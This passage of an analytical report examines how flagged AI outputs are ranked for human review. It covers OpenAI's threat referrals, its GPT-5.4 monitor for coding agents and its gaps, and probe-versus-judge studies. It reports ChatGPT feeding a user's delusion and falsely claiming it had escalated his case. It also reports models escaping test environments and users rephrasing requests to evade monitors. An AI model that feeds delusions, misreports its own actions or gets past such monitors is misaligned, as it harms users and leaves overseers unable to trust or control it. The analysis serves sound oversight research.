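They also leave open what counts as one item. OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation. But if each conversation gets the score of its most suspicious message, long conversations would crowd the queue. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, independently of one another. A harmless conversation then has a 0.5% chance of at least one flag if it has five messages, and a 63% chance if it has 1,000. Averaging the scores avoids this, but can give a low score to a conversation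 with one dangerous request among 999 harmless messages.

### What referral counts can show

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) covers a post that OpenAI published on October 30. Over 200 referrals in a quarter is about two a day. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February, so the company made roughly one referral in the third quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users.

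That rate doesn't reveal coverage, because nobody knows how many users posed a serious threat. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. The post also had no counts of banned accounts or automatically ended chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

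Precision is uncertain too, because a referral is only a suspicion. OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. Authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to use.

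OpenAI reports child exploitation far more often than it refers threats of violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, whereas referring a threat of violence is largely a matter of OpenAI's judgement, so the gap doesn't show that one harm is 350 times as common as the other.

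In late 2026, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reported that a tiny group could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to review. At Meta's pace of about 130 items a day per reviewer, ten reviewers would need more than two years to read one million messages. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people also read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, so counting everyone who reads chats would overstate the capacity for safety review.

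Bot Mutiny describes OpenAI's plans to have ChatGPT end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and to pause the user's account temporarily if this happens several times. The software can act within seconds without taking up a reviewer's time, but it could mistakenly end the chat of a novelist writing about violence.

### When a flag or a report leads nowhere

In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. He had no history of mental illness (Fortune, 2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

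OpenAI may not have had any flags to act on when Brooks was using ChatGPT. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* notes that it is unclear whether the company was running such classifiers on ChatGPT conversations at the time. Existing tools could recognise the problem in the transcripts, so running them and giving someone the job of responding would have helped more than training a better classifier.

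Even a correct flag might not have led to human review, because the review process OpenAI described in August 2025 was for users planning to harm others. In the same post, OpenAI gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep, and acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger.

The best-documented failure came after Brooks had recognised the delusion himself. He asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, and it replied that it had escalated the case for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff, so no ranker had to find the case. He described serious psychological harm and offered them the transcripts. They told him how to change the name ChatGPT calls him. When he objected, they sent a general message about chatbots' factual mistakes, and his next attempt was no more successful.

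Better ranking does little if a company doesn't act on what its reviewers find. Suppose reviewers in the worked example recognise all 600 unsafe outputs in the top 2,000, but the company acts on only half of them, or 300. Raising the ranker's coverage from 60% to 70% would add 50 to that number if the company still acted on half, while acting on every confirmed case at the current coverage would add 300.

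Conversations like Brooks's could also take up too much of a queue that treats each message as a separate item. If one conversation had 200 flagged messages, it could use a tenth of the day's reviews, although a reviewer might need to read only a few of the messages to see the problem. Grouping them into one item would free nearly all of those reviews for other cases. The number of flags is also useful evidence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless conversation of 1,000 messages would have one false flag on average. Two hundred flags would be very unlikely to occur by chance, although a classifier that is unreliable on the topic could repeat the same mistake throughout a conversation.

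A response doesn't always have to involve a human reviewer. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports Adler's observation that OpenAI seemed to be doing something like this with GPT-5, using a router that could send sensitive messages to safer models.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. In March 2026 it reported that its monitor, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did, including the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts.

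If there were 10 million runs, people were alerted to 0.01% of them. If there were 50 million, the share was 0.002%. The company in the worked example reviews 0.2% of its outputs, which is 20 to 100 times as much. OpenAI's total is about seven alerts a day. A small team could read all of them, so the order would hardly matter. The monitor's threshold for raising an alert determines what people see.

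The number of alerts doesn't show how many were justified. In Yan and colleagues' tests of other agent monitors, between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false. The number also leaves out runs that the monitor never read. OpenAI put these at less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups. Out of 10 million runs, that could still be almost 10,000, or about ten times the number of alerts. Agents in unusual setups may also behave differently, so problems may not be as rare there.

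OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every problem that employees had independently reported, along with others they had not. This is encouraging, because a monitor that missed problems ordinary users could see would be of little use. If the employees' reports were a random sample of all problems, the result would also be a fair estimate of coverage. Even then, if employees had reported ten problems, flagging all ten would show only that coverage was above 74%, at 95% confidence.

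Employee reports can overstate a monitor's coverage because employees notice the most obvious problems. Suppose 100 runs contain a problem, which is obvious in 40 and subtle in 60. The monitor flags all the obvious ones and six of the subtle ones, so its coverage is 46%. Employees report 20 of the obvious problems and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flagged all 20, so its coverage measured against employee reports is 100%.

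A company could get better evidence by planting runs with known problems and counting how many the monitor flags. This avoids having to find rare problems in a random audit, and the planted runs can include attempts to evade the monitor. The result would apply only to the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant. OpenAI's researchers also check runs with other monitors, including older models, but this helps only as far as the models make different mistakes.

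As of March, OpenAI had not detected any sabotage in real use. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. These incidents happened in tests rather than in everyday coding, so they don't prove that the coding monitor missed anything. But they show why a period without detected incidents in one part of a company is weak evidence about another part.

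### Financial answers at a budget of 20%

Having a large language model read every output takes a lot of compute. A probe needs much less, because it uses internal states that the language model has already computed. *Confidently Wrong* cites 2026 papers on Anthropic's classifiers and Google's Gemini for examples of probes that already screen live traffic. These probes are part of cascades, in which a check that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. The second check can be another model, so we can't infer from the use of a cascade how much people read.

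In the tests for *Confidently Wrong*, three language models each answered about 6,100 questions that required calculations from company filings. In place of human review, a program compared the answers with reference figures. An answer counted as confident if the model gave a matching answer in all eight further attempts.

One output-based score, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true. Another combines P(True) with the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. The probe uses the model's internal states, averaged over the answer. The table shows the share of errors caught when people could review 20% of the answers.

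| Model | All errors: P(True), combined, probe | Confident errors: P(True), combined, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37%, 38%, 45% | 23%, 25%, 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36%, 38%, 38% | 7%, 11%, 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32%, 38%, 44% | 22%, 22%, 33% |

Choosing answers at random would catch 20% of either kind of error. On Llama's confident errors, both output-based scores did much worse than chance, because most of the answers they selected for review looked uncertain. For the other two models, they did barely better than chance. A second probe, which used the model's internal states from before it began its answer, caught 30% to 38% of the confident errors.

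The catch rates for all errors look modest partly because errors were common. Between 30% and 40% of the answers were wrong, so a perfect ranker could have caught only 50% to 66% of the errors. For Qwen, the main probe caught about two-thirds as many errors as a perfect ranker could have, and roughly two-thirds of the answers it would have sent for review were wrong.

Some of the probe's success may have little to do with what the model learned in training. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen with random parameters, its AUC was still 0.625. Superficial features of the text, such as its length, may help predict which answers are wrong. The trained model's probe had an AUC of 0.766 on confident answers, and the fair baseline for that result is about 0.63 rather than the 0.5 expected from chance.

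### Probes and AI judges at a budget of 5%

*Auditing the Judge*, from November 2026, compares a probe with an AI judge on mathematics problems. Three models solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, and the harder MATH set, and each then judged its own answers. The judge's score was the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes, this is correct". The probe's score came from the model's internal states just before that verdict. Both scores therefore came from the same judgment, and each could be used to select 5% of the answers for review.

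| Model and problem set | Share of answers wrong | Highest possible coverage | Judge's coverage | Probe's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

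The probe caught more errors in every case, and its advantage was generally larger where errors were rarer. This is partly because, when errors are common, the number of answers people can review limits how many errors any ranker can catch. For example, nearly every answer the probe selected from Llama's MATH results was wrong, so no ranker could have done noticeably better.

The probe's advantage also depended on the review budget. With 20% of answers reviewed, the probe and the judge caught about the same share of Gemma's and Qwen's errors on GSM8K. For Qwen on GSM8K, the judge had a higher AUC, 0.873 against 0.858, although the difference was within the margin of error. A company that selected by AUC might have picked the judge and caught 31% of errors at its actual budget, when the probe would have caught 40%.

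*Auditing the Judge* proves a formula that explains the mismatch. Take a random unsafe output and a second output drawn at random from the whole queue. The chance that the unsafe one ranks higher equals the coverage averaged over every possible budget, because the second output's place works like a randomly chosen cut-off. If the second output is also unsafe, which happens with probability π, the chance is one half. Otherwise it is the AUC. Therefore

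average coverage = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC

In the worked example, π is 0.1%, so an AUC of 0.99 means an average coverage of 98.95%. But in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the same AUC gave only 62% coverage with 2,000 reviews. The average is higher because it gives a budget of 900,000 reviews the same weight as a budget of 2,000.

The researchers also tried solving problems again instead of sending the answers to a person. They generated five new solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, which corrected 120 of Llama's 1,308 answers but made 28 correct answers wrong. When the system could retry only 10% of the problems, choosing them with the probe raised accuracy 2.2 percentage points more than choosing at random and 1.2 points more than using the judge. For Gemma, the probe and the judge did equally well. As in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, the errors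 that are easiest to find aren't necessarily the ones the next step can fix.

### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

Both studies concern wrong answers, and their percentages don't carry over to unsafe outputs, mainly because unsafe outputs are much rarer. In the most favourable row of the table, Gemma on GSM8K, the probe selected 66 answers, of which about 39 were wrong and 27 were right, a false positive rate of 2.2%. With the same coverage and false positive rate, the company in the worked example would have to review about 22,000 outputs a day to find 487 unsafe ones, a precision of 2.2%, compared with 59% on the mathematics problems.

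Labels are also easier to get for mathematics, because a program can check thousands of numerical answers, while a person has to judge whether an output is unsafe. The financial probes could learn from well over a thousand wrong answers per model. The company in the worked example would find that many unsafe outputs in three days, but most would be of kinds its ranker already recognises.

A serious limitation of probes is that they often perform worse on data that differs from their training data. In *Confidently Wrong*, training a probe on one set of financial questions and testing it on another lowered its AUC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the output-based scores. In *Auditing the Judge*, moving between two sets of mathematics problems lowered the AUC by 0.04 to 0.27, and the judge then outperformed the probe in five of six comparisons. The mathematics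 tests also changed the models' numerical precision and the maximum length of their replies, so the change of problems may not explain the whole loss. Still, a probe that does worse on a different set of mathematics problems is unlikely to be reliable on a new kind of harm.

A company could therefore use a probe for harms with plenty of recent labels and an AI judge for the others. *Auditing the Judge* recommends the judge when a company has no labelled examples from the setting where it will use the probe. That recommendation assumes that nobody is trying to fool the system. A person seeking dangerous instructions may rephrase a request until it gets past the monitor, whereas a mathematics problem doesn't change in response to the score.

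The result about confident errors is more likely to apply to safety. A score that relies on hesitation can fill the review budget with hesitant outputs and do worse than chance on the rest. A model that fluently answers a harmful request may show no hesitation. Karne found that safety monitors caught more of the harmful requests that a model refused than of those it answered. A company can check for this problem by measuring coverage at its actual review budget, separately for outputs with and without obvious warning signs.

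### The losses behind the scores

The probe for financial answers uses log loss, weighted so that right and wrong answers count equally. The mathematics study's main probe averages the scores of five small neural networks. Neither study compared pointwise losses with pairwise or top-weighted ones, so their results show that reading internal states is useful, but not whether a different loss would have caught more errors with the same amount of human review.

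Much less is known about the systems OpenAI uses on ChatGPT. In its posts of August 2025 and April 2026, the company named the types of tools but not the losses it trains them with. In the earlier post, OpenAI wrote that it had failed to block some content because a classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. This adjustment would not change the order of the scores.

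The coding monitor is a general-purpose language model that judges each run as a whole. Such a monitor depends on its instructions and general training, and may not use a ranking loss. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then one every six months. According to Rijo, the report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect violence and other threats, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing particular measurements.
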